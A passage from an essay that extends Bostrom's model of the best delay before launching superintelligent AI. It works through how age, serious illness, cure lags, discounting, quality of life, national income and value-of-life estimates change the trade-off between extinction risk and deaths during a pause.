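Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher sceptical of pausing, debated a similar calculation on the EA Forum with a commenter in his mid-twenties. Barnett supposed that AI carries a 2% risk of extinction and that a ten-year pause would halve it. About 68 million people would die each year during the pause. If AI-driven medicine could have saved them, the pause would lead to 680 million preventable deaths, or 8.3% of the world's population, in exchange for reducing the risk by one percentage point. He granted that most of those who died would be elderly.

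The commenter agreed that a pause is bad for people now alive if it lowers the risk by less than about one percentage point a year, but he expected a pause to lower it by notably more. From a purely selfish standpoint, he said, slowing AI down was strongly in his interest because his chance of dying in the next 20 years was so low. He said he would be much more opposed if he expected to die of old age within five years.

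Barnett replied that a typical 25-year-old American man has a 4.3% chance of dying before 45, at 2019 death rates. He thought his own chance of being killed by AI in the same period was about as high. The 4.3% figure surprised the commenter, who later estimated his own risk at 1.5% to 3% because he had none of the illnesses that cause some of those deaths.

Newer data change the figure little. The Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, which uses 2023 rates, gives 5.0%, and the 2024 rates of Arias and colleagues give 4.4%. For women the figure is 2.2%. The reference curve gives 2.4%, so it fits women, and men as healthy as the commenter believed he was, better than it fits the average young man.

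In the base case, 20 years of safety work lowers the risk from 20% to 2.4%. For a 25-year-old, removing almost 18 points of risk is well worth a 4.3% chance of dying during the wait, and their best delay on the reference curve is 21.5 years.

Barnett's own numbers make the comparison much closer. A ten-year pause lowers the risk by one percentage point, and about 1.7% of 25-year-old men die within ten years. If a successful launch is followed by 1,400 years of life, a 25-year-old man can expect about 1,372 years whether the launch happens now or in ten years. A 25-year-old woman gains about 14 years by waiting. So even on assumptions chosen to make a pause look bad, it does not shorten a typical 25-year-old's expected life. The 8.3% is an average that mostly reflects people far older.

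The commenter then imagined a launch two years away with a 98% chance of success, and a 20-year pause that would raise it to 99%. He rightly conceded that Barnett had a point in this case, since the pause would reduce the expected life of an average man of his age by roughly 30 years. They disagreed far more about how dangerous AI is, and how much a pause would help, than about a 25-year-old's situation.

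### Waiting for medicine without superintelligence

All these calculations assume that only a launch can end ageing. One reader of Bostrom's post objected that today's 30- and 40-year-olds might live long enough for ordinary medicine to end it. The reader complained that the paper is careful about rates of safety progress but never estimates this probability.

Bostrom allows for this possibility, and adds that an anti-ageing therapy could postpone the best launch date even before anyone has it, if people can foresee it. But he expects AI systems short of superintelligence to lower death rates only slowly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and reach people across the world. In the discussion of his paper, he also said that progress on longevity had been slow so far, and that expensive treatments might do little for the world as a whole.

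Ordinary progress in lowering death rates would change the best delay only a little. The Social Security Administration's *2026 Long Range Demographic Assumptions* (2026) projects that US death rates will fall by 0.73% a year in its middle case, with a range from 0.27% to 1.24%. At 0.73%, the best delay grows from 19.0 to 19.8 years for a 30-year-old and by about two months for a 60-year-old. Even at 1.24%, the best delay for a 30-year-old would be only 20.5 years.

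Bostrom suggests that if a real breakthrough made people confident of a 90% fall in the rate of age-related decline within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years, when the risk from launching would be minimal. The risk of dying during that wait would be no greater than during a wait of less than ten years today, because five years at the present death rate plus 45 years at a tenth of it equals 9.5 years at the present rate.

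This holds if everyone's death rate falls by 90%. A therapy that only slowed ageing would do less, because it would keep a person's death rate from rising but not lower it. The table gives the best delay in the base case for both kinds of therapy, each arriving in five years.

| Age now | No new therapy | Ageing slows by 90% | Death rate falls by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19 years | 33 years | 34 years |
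| 40 | 14 | 21 | 28 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 13 | 22 |
| 60 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 17 |
| 70 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 80 | None | None | None |

Both therapies help young people about equally, because their death rates are already low. The difference is large for a 60-year-old. Slowed ageing would hold their death rate at about 1.5%, which is high enough that they should launch almost as soon as they would without the therapy. A therapy that cut the death rate itself would let them wait 17 years.

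Neither therapy changes the best delay for people over about 70. On the reference curve, 13% of 70-year-olds and 20% of 75-year-olds die within five years, so a 75-year-old who waits for the therapy is as likely to die before it arrives as to die in an immediate launch. In the base case, a 50-year wait isn't best for anyone. With either therapy, about 6% of 30-year-olds and 58% of 60-year-olds would die during that wait, so Bostrom's remark that most people could expect to live to see such a launch holds only up to the late fifties.

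Young people could also wait for a cure that was decades away. At the 2024 death rates reported by Arias and colleagues, 80% of 30-year-olds will still be alive in 40 years, compared with 2% of 60-year-olds. If medicine were certain to end ageing in 40 years without superintelligence, a 30-year-old who never launched could expect about 1,150 years of life. That is slightly more than an immediate launch offers at a 20% risk, but well short of the 1,335 from a launch after 19 years. A 60-year-old who waited for the same cure could expect about 57 years. The reader's objection is therefore strong for people under 40 and has almost no force for people over 60. But nobody knows the chance of such a cure, and a 30-year-old who thought it 50% likely should cut its value by nearly half.

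Cryonics might let some older people wait too. It preserves a person's body or brain at very low temperature after death, in the hope that future medicine can revive them. In the discussion of his paper, Bostrom listed it with longevity medicine as a way to lengthen the best delay. He thought there was a decent chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, and have for decades. Yet hardly anyone signs up, and he saw formidable social obstacles, including the break in a person's relationships and place in society.

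In the model, a 50% chance of revival after a successful launch halves a person's expected loss from dying while waiting, which affects the best delay about as much as halving their death rate. Since the death rate doubles with every eight years of age, this is like being eight years younger. The age at which waiting stops being worthwhile rises from 72 to 80, and the best delay for a 30-year-old rises from 19 years to about 23. A 5% chance of revival raises the cut-off age by only about seven months.

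## How do illness and a poor quality of life change the best delay?

A serious illness can predict a person's death rate much better than their age does. On the reference mortality curve, a healthy 35-year-old does best to wait about 16.5 years in the base case, and a healthy 65-year-old about three. If the 35-year-old learns they have a disease that leaves them five years to live on average, their launch-now threshold rises from 0.4% to about 65%. At today's risk of 20%, they should want an immediate launch, while the healthy 65-year-old should still prefer to wait.

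### Thresholds by prognosis

The constant-rate formula fits some serious illnesses better than it fits ordinary ageing, because these illnesses add a high death rate from the start. The table applies the formula to people with 20 years or less to live. The figures are new calculations from Bostrom's formula in the base case, and they assume for now that a cure is ready on launch day. The last column shows how fast the catastrophe probability, starting at 20%, would have to fall for any delay to help.

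| Expected years left | Chance of dying within a year | Launch-now threshold | Yearly fall in risk needed before any delay helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 90% | 98% |
| 2 | 39% | 82% | 86% |
| 5 | 18% | 65% | 55% |
| 10 | 10% | 48% | 33% |
| 20 | 5% | 32% | 18% |

The 90% threshold comes from comparing expected years of life. A launch with a 90% risk gives a person with a life expectancy of one year a 10% chance of living 1,400 years, or 140 expected years. Waiting a year would cut the risk to 81%, but 63% of people with this prognosis would die in the meantime, so the expected total would drop to about 99 years.

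At today's risk, even the large early safety gains that Bostrom imagines would justify a pause only for people with more than about 3.3 years left to live.

Even an illness that kills few patients each year can remove the case for waiting. At a 20% risk, delay stops helping once a person's death rate passes 2.7% a year, the rate of a 72-year-old on the reference curve. A 35-year-old reaches that rate with a disease that kills 2.6% of patients a year. Seven in eight of those patients are still alive after five years, which many would call a good prognosis.

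The best delay depends on when the danger comes as well as how large it is. Imagine a 50-year-old who faces a risky year, perhaps after a major operation, and who will be as healthy as anyone else their age if they survive it. Without the risky year, their best delay is 9.5 years, which gives them about 1,232 expected years, compared with 1,120 from an immediate launch. If the year adds a 5% chance of death, waiting 9.5 years is still better, because launching during that year gives up all the later safety gains. Once the added chance passes about 9%, the best delay jumps from 9.5 years to zero, which doesn't happen for a patient with a steady death rate.

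### The wait between launch and a cure

A successful launch does not cure anyone on the same day, and patients would go on dying at the old rate until treatments reached them. If k is the number of years between launch and a usable cure, the value of a successful launch to someone alive to see it becomes

V = (1 − e^(−m₀k)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀k) × 1/m₁

The first term counts the years they live while waiting for the cure. The second multiplies their chance of living to receive it by the 1,400 years that follow. Without discounting, and with life equally good before and after launch, the threshold is then

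p* = (m₀ − 1/V) / (m₀ + r)

A person with one year to live has a death rate m₀ of 1. With a five-year lag, their chance of living to receive the cure is e^(−5), or 0.67%. V is 0.99 + 0.0067 × 1,400, or 10.4 years, and the threshold is (1 − 0.096) / 1.105, or 82%. With a ten-year lag, their chance falls to about one in 22,000. V is then 1.06 years, barely more than the year they already have, and the threshold falls to 5%.

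| Expected years left | Cure at launch | Cure after 5 years | Cure after 10 years | Cure after 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 82% | 5% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 82% | 81% | 68% | 23% |
| 5 | 65% | 65% | 64% | 61% |
| 10 | 48% | 48% | 48% | 47% |
| 20 | 32% | 32% | 31% | 31% |

The people closest to death may have the least to gain from an early launch. If the cure takes ten years, an immediate launch at a 20% risk cuts the expected life of someone with one year left from twelve months to about ten. That person would do best if nobody launched in their lifetime. At the same risk, an immediate launch serves their interest only if the cure arrives within about eight and a half years. For someone with two years left, the limit is about 15 years. For people with five years or more left, how long the cure takes hardly matters.

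Even with a five-year lag, almost all the value of launch to a patient with a one-year life expectancy comes from the less than 1% chance of living to receive the cure. The 82% threshold therefore depends heavily on the assumption of a constant death rate. The patient's chance of reaching the cure is much smaller than the formula implies if the disease kills nearly everyone within three years, and larger if a minority of patients live far longer than average.

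For people who are merely growing old, a lag shortens the best delay instead, because what matters is their death rate when the cure arrives. On the reference curve, a five-year lag cuts a 60-year-old's best delay from about five years to three, almost exactly that of a 65-year-old with no lag. The age at which waiting stops helping falls from 72 to 67 with a five-year lag and to 62 with a ten-year lag.

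### How quickly could cures follow?

The best-known estimate comes from Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. His main prediction, quoted in Asimov Press' response, *Levers for Biological Progress*, was that this AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten.

Amodei argues that biology could speed up because a few discoveries, roughly one a year, drive more than half of its progress, and more and better researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, for example, but took another 25 years to turn it into a general gene-editing tool. He also expects limits that intelligence can't remove quickly, though. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, one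 experiment often depends on the last, and studies of long-term effects in people can take decades.

His range covers the years in which the lag matters most. For a person with one year left, the threshold falls from 82% with a five-year lag to 5% with a ten-year lag. A forecast of "five to ten years" is therefore too wide to settle whether that person should want to hurry.

Newer figures on drug development point towards the long end, unless AI changes how trials work. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) puts the median time in clinical development at 8.3 years for innovative drugs, and the whole path from research to approval at 12 to 15 years. The average length of trials rose from 83 months in 2008–2013 to 90 months in 2014–2018. Regulators are not the main obstacle, because the US drug agency, the FDA, has cut its review time from 26.6 months to 9.9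 since 1992. OpenAI's account of the bottleneck is more credible because the company sells AI to researchers and has a strong reason to stress AI's promise.

If launch shortened only drug discovery, and trials still took 8.3 years, the threshold for someone with one year left would be 23%, just above today's risk in the base case. OpenAI cites an estimate that AI tools could cut the clinical phase by more than 20%. A 20% cut would bring it to about 6.6 years and raise the threshold to nearly 60%. By mid-2025, no drug that AI had discovered or designed had completed phase 3, the last stage of trials before approval.

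Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* distinguishes the chance that a drug works, currently about 10% for drugs entering trials, from the speed of the trial itself. Most AI work in biology aims to raise the success rate. That would spare patients the years lost to failed candidates, but each trial could still take as long as it does now. The essay adds that AI needs rich data from people, especially from small early studies, before it can propose good drugs, so part of the lag comes before the main trials begin.

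However, dying patients may not have to wait for approval. In early 2025, doctors and researchers at several institutions took six months to develop a personalised CRISPR therapy for one infant. The FDA also has a route for giving an experimental drug to a single patient, and OpenAI reports that four clients of one small cancer company were already using that route. With a six-month lag, the threshold for someone with one year left returns to 90%.

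The first treatment would not need to end ageing, either. If a drug arrived a year after launch and only returned a 35-year-old patient to normal health, they would have decades in which to receive later treatments, and their threshold would again be about 90%. For young people who are very sick, the lag that matters is therefore the time until a treatment can keep them alive. An 85-year-old with several failing organs may need many more of the new treatments at once.

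### Misery without a short prognosis

Bostrom says both the sick and the miserable should prefer an early launch, but misery has a much weaker effect than a high death rate. Without discounting, the 18.6% threshold for a person with 40 years left rises only to 18.9% if life after launch is twice as good as life before it, and to 19.1% if it is ten times as good. The effect is small because the quality of one year of waiting matters little compared with the 1,400 years that success brings.

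The same is true on the reference curve. If a 30-year-old's present life were worth nothing to them, their best delay would fall from 19.0 years to 17.9. For a 50-year-old, it would fall from 9.5 to 9.1. A person in chronic pain who expects to live for decades still has good reason to wait for a safer launch, which gives them their best chance of a long life without pain.

With discounting at 3% a year, a successful launch is worth only about 33 years of undiminished value to someone who is alive to see it, so a year spent in misery is no longer trivial by comparison. The table gives launch-now thresholds at that rate, again newly calculated from Bostrom's formula with no lag before a cure.

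| Expected years left | Life after success equally good | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.5% | 20.6% | 28.7% |
| 40 | 15.1% | 24.7% | 32.4% |
| 10 | 42.2% | 48.7% | 53.9% |
| 1 | 88.0% | 89.4% | 90.4% |

For someone with 40 years left, if life after success is twice as good as life now, an immediate launch is best when the risk is below about 25%. If it is ten times as good, that threshold rises to about 32%. Today's 20% risk is below both thresholds, so an immediate launch is best in either case. If the risk were 50%, the best wait would be 6.7 years in the first case and 4.1 years in the second.

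Poor quality of life changes the best delay most for people who are not dying. With 60 years left and a 3% discount rate, a person whose life would not improve after launch should wait about six years, while one whose life would become twice as good should launch at once. With one year left, even a tenfold improvement adds only about two points to the threshold. Poor quality of life is therefore a strong reason to launch early mainly for young people who discount the future heavily. Even for them, the formula assumes that relief begins on the day of launch, but new treatments for pain or depression would first need trials.

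### How much would patients give up?

These thresholds treat every year as equal and assume that people judge a gamble by its average result. Researchers have two main ways of asking patients how they weigh life against health. In a standard gamble, patients say what risk of death they would accept for better health. In a time trade-off, they say how much of their remaining life they would give up for it. *Individual differences in the use of the response scale determine valuations* points out that the gamble also measures people's attitude to risk, and the trade-off also measures their attitude to time. Many people also refuse to give up any life for a modest improvement in health.

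The most relevant evidence on very old patients comes from *Health values of hospitalized patients 80 years or older* (1998). Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues interviewed 414 patients aged 80 or over at four academic medical centres and asked how much of a year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. On average, patients valued twelve months in their current health the same as 9.7 months in excellent health. Only 31% rated their quality of life as excellent or very good, yet 69% would give up at most one month of the twelve for excellent health.

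Six per cent of the patients would have traded a year in their present state for two weeks or less in excellent health. For them, life in excellent health was worth at least 25 times as much as life now, well above the tenfold difference in the table. Patients' answers were also hard to predict, because quality-of-life ratings and depression scores were only modestly related to how much time they would trade.

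Relatives also misjudged patients' wishes. The Los Angeles Times' *Long Life Rates Over Health, Aged Say* reported that most of the study's 300 surrogates were spouses or adult children. On average, surrogates thought patients would give up more time than they would, and a fifth overestimated it by three months or more. When Tsevat and colleagues asked surviving patients again a year later, the patients were willing to give up slightly less time than before.

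The study measured how much time these patients would give up for excellent health, so it doesn't directly show what risk of death they would accept. Roughly, someone who cares only about their average number of healthy years, and would swap twelve months for 9.7 healthy ones, would also accept up to a 19% chance of immediate death in return for excellent health during the time they had left. For the 69% who would give up a month at most, the limit is about 8%. Most people dislike gambling with their lives, so the true figures are probably lower.

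Both limits are below the 20% risk of the base case, but they apply to a much smaller gain. Patients were offered better health for the same remaining time, while a successful launch offers centuries of life. A patient who refuses to trade months for health might refuse the launch because it puts those months at risk, or welcome it because it offers so much more life. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* brings together studies from five centres in which people who placed a higher value on prolonging life gave up fewer years for health, which is consistent with either reaction.

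The patients also had to be well enough to understand the task, so the sickest are missing. Surveys of the general public suggest that older people rate imagined states of ill health lower than younger people do. *A note on the relationship between age and health-related quality of life* (Cubi-Molla, Shah and colleagues, 2018) found this among the oldest respondents in British data. A systematic review, *Preferences for health-related quality of life*, describes British and American studies with the same broad pattern, though not a steady decline at every age. The hospital patients were judging their own lives, which makes their answers the better guide to how much an old person stands to lose. By those answers, most have a good deal to lose, and their case for an early launch rests more on a high death rate than on a poor quality of life.

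### Rich and poor countries

People in poor countries tend to have a lower quality of life and higher death rates, but they are also much younger on average. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth can differ by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest nations. He argues that the gap in average remaining years is much narrower because people in poor countries are younger, but that they still have fewer years left.

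Figures from the *Aging Demographic Data Sheet 2018*, published by IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, suggest that the typical person in a poor country may well have more years left than the typical person in a rich one. For 2010–2015, life expectancy at birth averaged about 80 years in high-income countries and 61 in low-income ones, while the median age was 40 in the rich group and 18 in the poor one. Bostrom's shortcut, which subtracts median age from life expectancy, gives 40 remaining years in rich countries and 42 in poor ones. It understates the figure for poor countries, because deaths in early childhood pull down life expectancy at birth and an 18-year-old has already survived those years.

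At any age, however, people in poor countries can expect fewer remaining years. A 65-year-old man could expect 12.8 more years in a low-income country and 18.1 in a high-income one. Men in low-income countries could expect 15 more years at age 61.5, nearly eight years earlier than men in high-income countries. For women, the gap was about nine years. On the reference curve, this is roughly equivalent to doubling the death rate at the same age. It would cut the best delay for a 60-year-old from about five years to under two, without accounting for cures reaching poor countries later.

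The typical person in a low-income country should still prefer a longer delay than the typical person in a high-income one. An 18-year-old whose death rate is twice that on the reference curve has a best delay of about 21 years, compared with 14 for a 40-year-old on the curve. The 18-year-old's death rate would have to be nearly seven times that on the curve for the two delays to be equal. Heavy discounting could shorten the young person's best delay, because life in poverty has more room to improve.

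People with little time left are most common where populations are old and short-lived. The Austrian Academy of Sciences' *alternative indicators of age and population ageing* shows that the countries of the former Soviet Union have by far the highest shares in Europe of people with 15 years or less to live. IIASA put the share at 16.5% in Latvia and 15.6% in Ukraine in 2015. Low-income countries had only about nine such people for every 100 younger adults, compared with 15 or 16 in high-income countries. On the reference curve, a person with 15 years left is about 70, and their best delay is less than a year.

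## How does the value placed on a very long life alter the differences between ages?

The best delays given so far for each age were calculated by valuing a person's thousandth year of life as much as their next one. Changing that assumption matters most for the young, whose long delays depend on the idea that they lose almost nothing from a later launch. The best delays below are new calculations from Bostrom's formulas, using the base case and the reference mortality curve.

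### Impatience and a better life

Suppose first that people discount future years at 3%, and then that life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now.

| Age now | Base case | 3% discounting, life equally good | 3% discounting, life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 24.1 years | 25.2 | 5.6 |
| 30 | 19.0 | 20.1 | 5.2 |
| 40 | 14.1 | 15.3 | 4.5 |
| 50 | 9.5 | 10.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 | 5.1 | 6.3 | 1.4 |
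| 70 | 0.9 | 2.0 | None |

Discounting alone lengthens the wait by about a year. If life is equally good before and after launch, a year spent waiting is as good as the year it replaces, so an impatient person has no reason to hurry. Waiting also postpones the danger, which an impatient person prefers. At a 20% risk and a 3% discount rate, postponing the danger by a year is worth as much as cutting the risk by 0.6 percentage points. The age at which waiting stops helping rises from 72 to 75.

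The result reverses when life after success is twice as good, because waiting then postpones something better. To someone alive to see it, a successful launch is worth about 65 discounted years of present-quality life. A one-year delay reduces that value by 3%, or about two years, but adds one year of ordinary life. The net loss is about one year in 65, or 1.5%, at every age.

*The Paradox of Doom* explains that for a purely selfish person, a yearly chance of dying works exactly like a discount rate. In the base case, the death rate is the only such rate, and it is about 13 times higher at age 50 than at 20. Adding the 3% loss to both brings the totals to 3.03% and 3.4%, which is why the young now differ so little from one another. From about age 66, the death rate is high enough that an immediate launch is best.

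The size of this effect depends on the discount rate. If life after success is twice as good, the best delay at a rate of 1.5% is 10.7 years at age 20 and 5.8 years at age 50. At 5%, it is 2.1 years at age 20 and 11 months at age 50. Economists' models of whole economies typically use a rate of about 5%. Experiments on individuals find much higher rates, averaging about 33% a year in a meta-analysis reported in *The Paradox of Doom*, and people seem to be less patient about health than about money. These high rates probably reflect the circumstances of each experiment as much as a settled attitude to the future. At 33%, the best delay depends heavily on whether life gets better. Every adult does best to launch at once if life after success is twice as good, but a 30-year-old does best to wait more than 25 years if it is only equally good.

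### How much better could life become?

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, gives a reason to doubt that wealth alone could make life twice as good for people who are already comfortable. Jones, an economist at Stanford, asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for much faster economic growth. He measures the value of a year of life by a person's consumption c, meaning what they spend and use in a year:

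u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

Here γ sets how fast extra consumption loses its value, and ū is a constant that makes life worth more than death. If γ is above 1, u(c) never exceeds ū, however high consumption gets.

Jones sets ū from evidence that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, or about six times their yearly consumption of $40,000. With γ = 2 and average US consumption counted as 1, ū is 7. An average American's year is then worth 6 out of a maximum of 7, so unlimited wealth could improve it by only a sixth. The value of a longer life has no such limit, because a second century at the same standard of living is worth as much as the first.

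He then compares two kinds of benefit. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, and the death rate either stays the same or falls by half, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200.

| γ | Acceptable extinction risk, faster growth only | Acceptable extinction risk, faster growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|
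| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption raises the acceptable extinction risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Jones explains that lower mortality is "in the same units" as extinction risk, because both affect the chance of being alive. When he lowers the discount rate to nearly zero, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% for infinite consumption alone, but rises to 91% with a halved death rate.

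His model has one death rate for all ages, counts people not yet born, and offers only a choice between adopting AI and never adopting it. But the calculation by age can still use his limit on how much wealth improves life. If only wealth improves after launch, life for an average American gets at most a sixth better. At a 3% discount rate, the best delay is then 16.3 years at age 20, 8.3 at 50 and 4.8 at 60. These delays are much closer to the base case than to the delays for a life twice as good.

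For someone who consumes a quarter of the US average, a year is worth 3 out of 7, and becoming rich could more than double that value, so Jones expects poor people to accept bigger gambles than rich people. Doubling the value of a comfortable person's life would take something other than money, such as freedom from pain or depression. If life after success were ten times as good and the discount rate stayed the same, even a 20-year-old should launch immediately at today's 20% risk.

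Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, added pauses to Jones's first, simpler model, in which society runs a dangerous AI for a chosen number of years and then shuts it down. He also let the economy grow by 2% a year without AI. This growth makes AI less necessary, and in the most affected case it cuts the optimal number of years to run the AI from 37 to 15. A six-month pause that lowered the yearly extinction risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9% helped only if extra consumption kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the pause lowered the risk to 0.9%. In the other cases, the loss from postponing growth outweighed the benefit of the added safety.

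When Houlden let the length of the pause vary, with the yearly risk falling by about 10% for each year of pausing, he found best pauses of 5 and 13 years in some cases and no pause in most others. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind these results. The code had picked the best pause among nearby options instead of the best one overall, and the corrected version finds that pausing is best in more cases. He left the original table in place, so its zeros, which mean no pause, are not reliable. His extension also leaves out any gain in lifespan, so it shows how waiting affects people who want AI's wealth but not how it affects people with little time left to live.

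### When each extra year is worth less than the last

People may also value extra years less the more of them they already have, even if they are not impatient. Bostrom illustrates this with a coin flip in which heads doubles a person's remaining lifespan and tails kills them immediately. He thinks few people would accept, and some would refuse even if heads came with a bonus of $10,000 or an extra year. Someone who cares only about their average remaining years should be indifferent to the flip, and should accept it with any bonus.

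He models this attitude with the function

u(x) = x^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

where x is the number of years a person gets, discounted and adjusted for quality. This γ applies to years of life and is separate from the one Jones applies to consumption. At zero, every year counts the same. Studies in health economics find that the value people put on a length of life grows roughly as that length to the power of 0.65 to 0.85, and Bostrom takes 0.74 as his middle case, which makes γ equal to 0.26.

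With that value, heads would have to multiply a person's remaining life by about 2.55 to make the coin flip acceptable. The prize of a successful launch is far bigger than that, so for someone with 40 years left, the highest acceptable risk in a choice between launching now and never falls only from 97% to 93%. Nobody has actually had to choose between 100 and 1,400 years of life, so applying the exponent to such long lives is a guess. Bostrom also tries an exponential function that caps the value of any life, however long, at that of 250 years counted at full value. It gives similar delays for moderate prizes and longer ones for very large prizes.

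Adding γ = 0.26 to the version with 3% discounting and a doubled quality of life lengthens the best delay by about two years at every age up to 60. It rises from 5.6 years to 7.6 at age 20, from 3.3 to 5.2 at age 50, and from 1.4 to 3.3 at age 60. A 70-year-old, who would otherwise launch at once, should wait about 13 months. (An 80-year-old should wait about six days, an oddity of the formula, which puts an enormous value on the first few days of remaining life.)

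By this measure the young and the old become more cautious by about the same amount. But the formula first averages over the chance of dying during the wait, which shortens x a little, and then applies the curve only to the gamble of the launch. It therefore counts a death from illness while waiting as a small loss from the average, but a death in a failed launch as a severe loss. A person who is wary of losing their life early has no obvious reason to mind one more than the other.

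If the curve applies to both, the extra wait is still about two years at age 20, because a 20-year-old is unlikely to die while waiting. It shrinks to about 16 months at 60 and under six months at 70. Under this more consistent treatment, the young become more cautious than the old. Without discounting or any improvement in quality, the same change would lengthen a 50-year-old's best delay by less than a month, because waiting is also a gamble.

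### A prize of 20 years

A successful launch might not end ageing. Suppose it adds 20 years to a person's remaining life whenever it happens, quality of life stays the same, and future years are not discounted. A 20-year-old would then be risking 59 expected years to gain 20, and an 80-year-old would be risking nine for the same gain.

| Age now | Expected years left | Highest acceptable risk, launching now or never | Best delay |
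|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 59 | 25% | 28.1 years |
| 30 | 49 | 29% | 23.3 |
| 40 | 40 | 33% | 18.4 |
| 50 | 31 | 39% | 13.6 |
| 60 | 22 | 47% | 8.8 |
| 70 | 15 | 57% | 4.2 |
| 80 | 9 | 68% | None |

With a prize of 1,400 years, the highest acceptable risk in a now-or-never choice was above 95% for nearly everyone. With a prize of 20 years, people of different ages can disagree about whether to launch at all. If the risk were fixed at 30%, for example, AI would benefit people over 40 but leave people in their twenties worse off.

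When people can choose the launch date, the best delay is about four years longer than in the base case for those up to 60, and slightly less than four years longer at 70. Here, a person who dies while waiting misses only the 20 extra years, but if the launch fails they lose all their remaining life. In the first year of waiting, a 50-year-old loses about 23 days of expected life and gains more than a year from the lower risk.

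The differences between ages hardly change, because placing less value on a very long life lowers the highest risk at which launching now is best by roughly half or a little more at every age, and about four years of safety work and ageing offset that. A 30-year-old can expect 49 years if nobody ever launches, 55 if the launch is immediate and 67 if it comes after 23 years.

If life also became twice as good, the case for launching would be much stronger. For someone with 40 years left, Bostrom puts the highest acceptable risk at 67%, or 93% if life became ten times as good.

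### A life that is complete at 70

Some people feel that a life is complete at about 70, and that dying after that is no great loss. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view. He discusses it mainly as a rule for deciding whose interests deserve priority, but a person can also hold it about their own life.

Under the strict form of this view, years before 70 count fully and later years count for nothing. A 20-year-old on the reference curve can expect to live about 47 of the 50 years before age 70. A perfectly safe launch would raise this only to about 49, and an immediate launch at a 20% risk would cut it to 39. If the only choice were to launch now or never, nobody of any age should accept a risk above about 7%.

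Young people still gain a little from a late launch, which protects them from dying in their fifties and sixties. The best delay is 25.6 years at age 20, 20.9 at 30 and 16.7 at 40, which is 1.5 to 3 years longer than in the base case. For people aged about 50 to 70, a launch would either come too late to prevent many early deaths or still be too dangerous, so they do best if nobody launches before they turn 70. People over 70 neither gain nor lose from a launch.

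This result depends on later years being worth nothing. If each year after 70 were worth a tenth as much as an earlier one, 1,400 years would still be worth a great deal, and the best delay for people under 70 would be only about three months longer than in the base case. The best delay for people over 70 would not change, because the years they spend waiting would also be worth a tenth as much.

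Bostrom doubts that many people would hold even the weaker view if they thought about what a successful launch could offer. Old age now brings illness, loneliness and the loss of independence, and he suspects that people who see little value in living past 70 are judging those conditions rather than the extra years. A person with restored health, whose friends and family could also expect to live on, might want those years badly. That seems right for most people, though some may sincerely feel that 70 good years are enough.

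### What people pay to stay alive

Economists measure how much people value their own survival by how much money they will give up for a small reduction in their risk of dying. If a worker wants an extra $1,200 a year to take a job with an added 1-in-10,000 chance of death, the implied "value of a statistical life" is $12 million.

Aldy and Viscusi, in *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects*, found that the value of a statistical life rises and then falls with age. In US wage data for 2000, it was $3.7 million for workers aged 18 to 24, $9.7 million for those aged 35 to 44 and $3.4 million for those aged 55 to 62. Part of the decline came from differences between generations, so adjusting for year of birth flattened the curve. *A Tale of the Tails* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2024) reports the adjusted figures in 2022 dollars as $6.1 million at age 18, a peak of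 $14.3 million at 46 and $9.4 million at 62.

The value of each remaining year peaks at $686,000 at age 54, compared with an average of $516,000. The same method gives about $220,000 at age 18. If these figures measured how good people's present lives are, the best delay would be longer at 54 than at 18, reversing the usual order. At a 3% discount rate, with each year after launch worth twice today's average, it would fall from 5.6 years to 1.3 at age 18 and rise from 2.6 years to 4.5 at age 54.

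But young people accept little money for taking risks partly because they have little money, and the curve closely follows income over a lifetime. Choosing a launch date means weighing one risk of death against another, so a person's wealth should not decide it. The wage figures are better evidence that middle-aged people fear for their lives at least as much as young people do, although they have fewer years to lose.

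Estimates of the value of a statistical life conflict for people past working age. In *Valuing Statistical Life Using Seniors' Medical Spending*, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Saha (2023) estimated it from how much Americans aged 67 to 97 spent on care that lengthened their lives. The average was below $1 million, and the value fell with age and was higher for people in better health. A later version of the study, *The Value of Statistical Life for Seniors*, puts the average at about $1 million. Kniesner and Viscusi describe a survey about treatments to prevent asthma deaths that found much higher values of $9.4 million at age 66, $4.9 million at 85 and $2.3 million at 92.

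The disagreement matters for old people who discount the future, because their best delay depends on how much they value a year now relative to a year after launch. At a 3% discount rate, a 70-year-old should want an immediate launch unless a year now is worth more than about two-thirds of a year afterwards. Tsevat and colleagues interviewed hospital patients over 80, who valued a year in their current health at about four-fifths of a year in excellent health. A 70-year-old who felt the same, and expected a successful launch to bring only excellent health, should wait nine or ten months.

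## Which age and health groups would gain from a pause of a given length?

A person can gain from a pause much longer than the one they would choose. In the base case, the best delay for a 50-year-old is 9.5 years, but a 15-year pause would still give them about 1,200 expected years of life, compared with 1,120 from an immediate launch. Someone judging a proposed ten-year pause therefore needs to know only whether it would leave them better off than no pause.

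### A test for any pause

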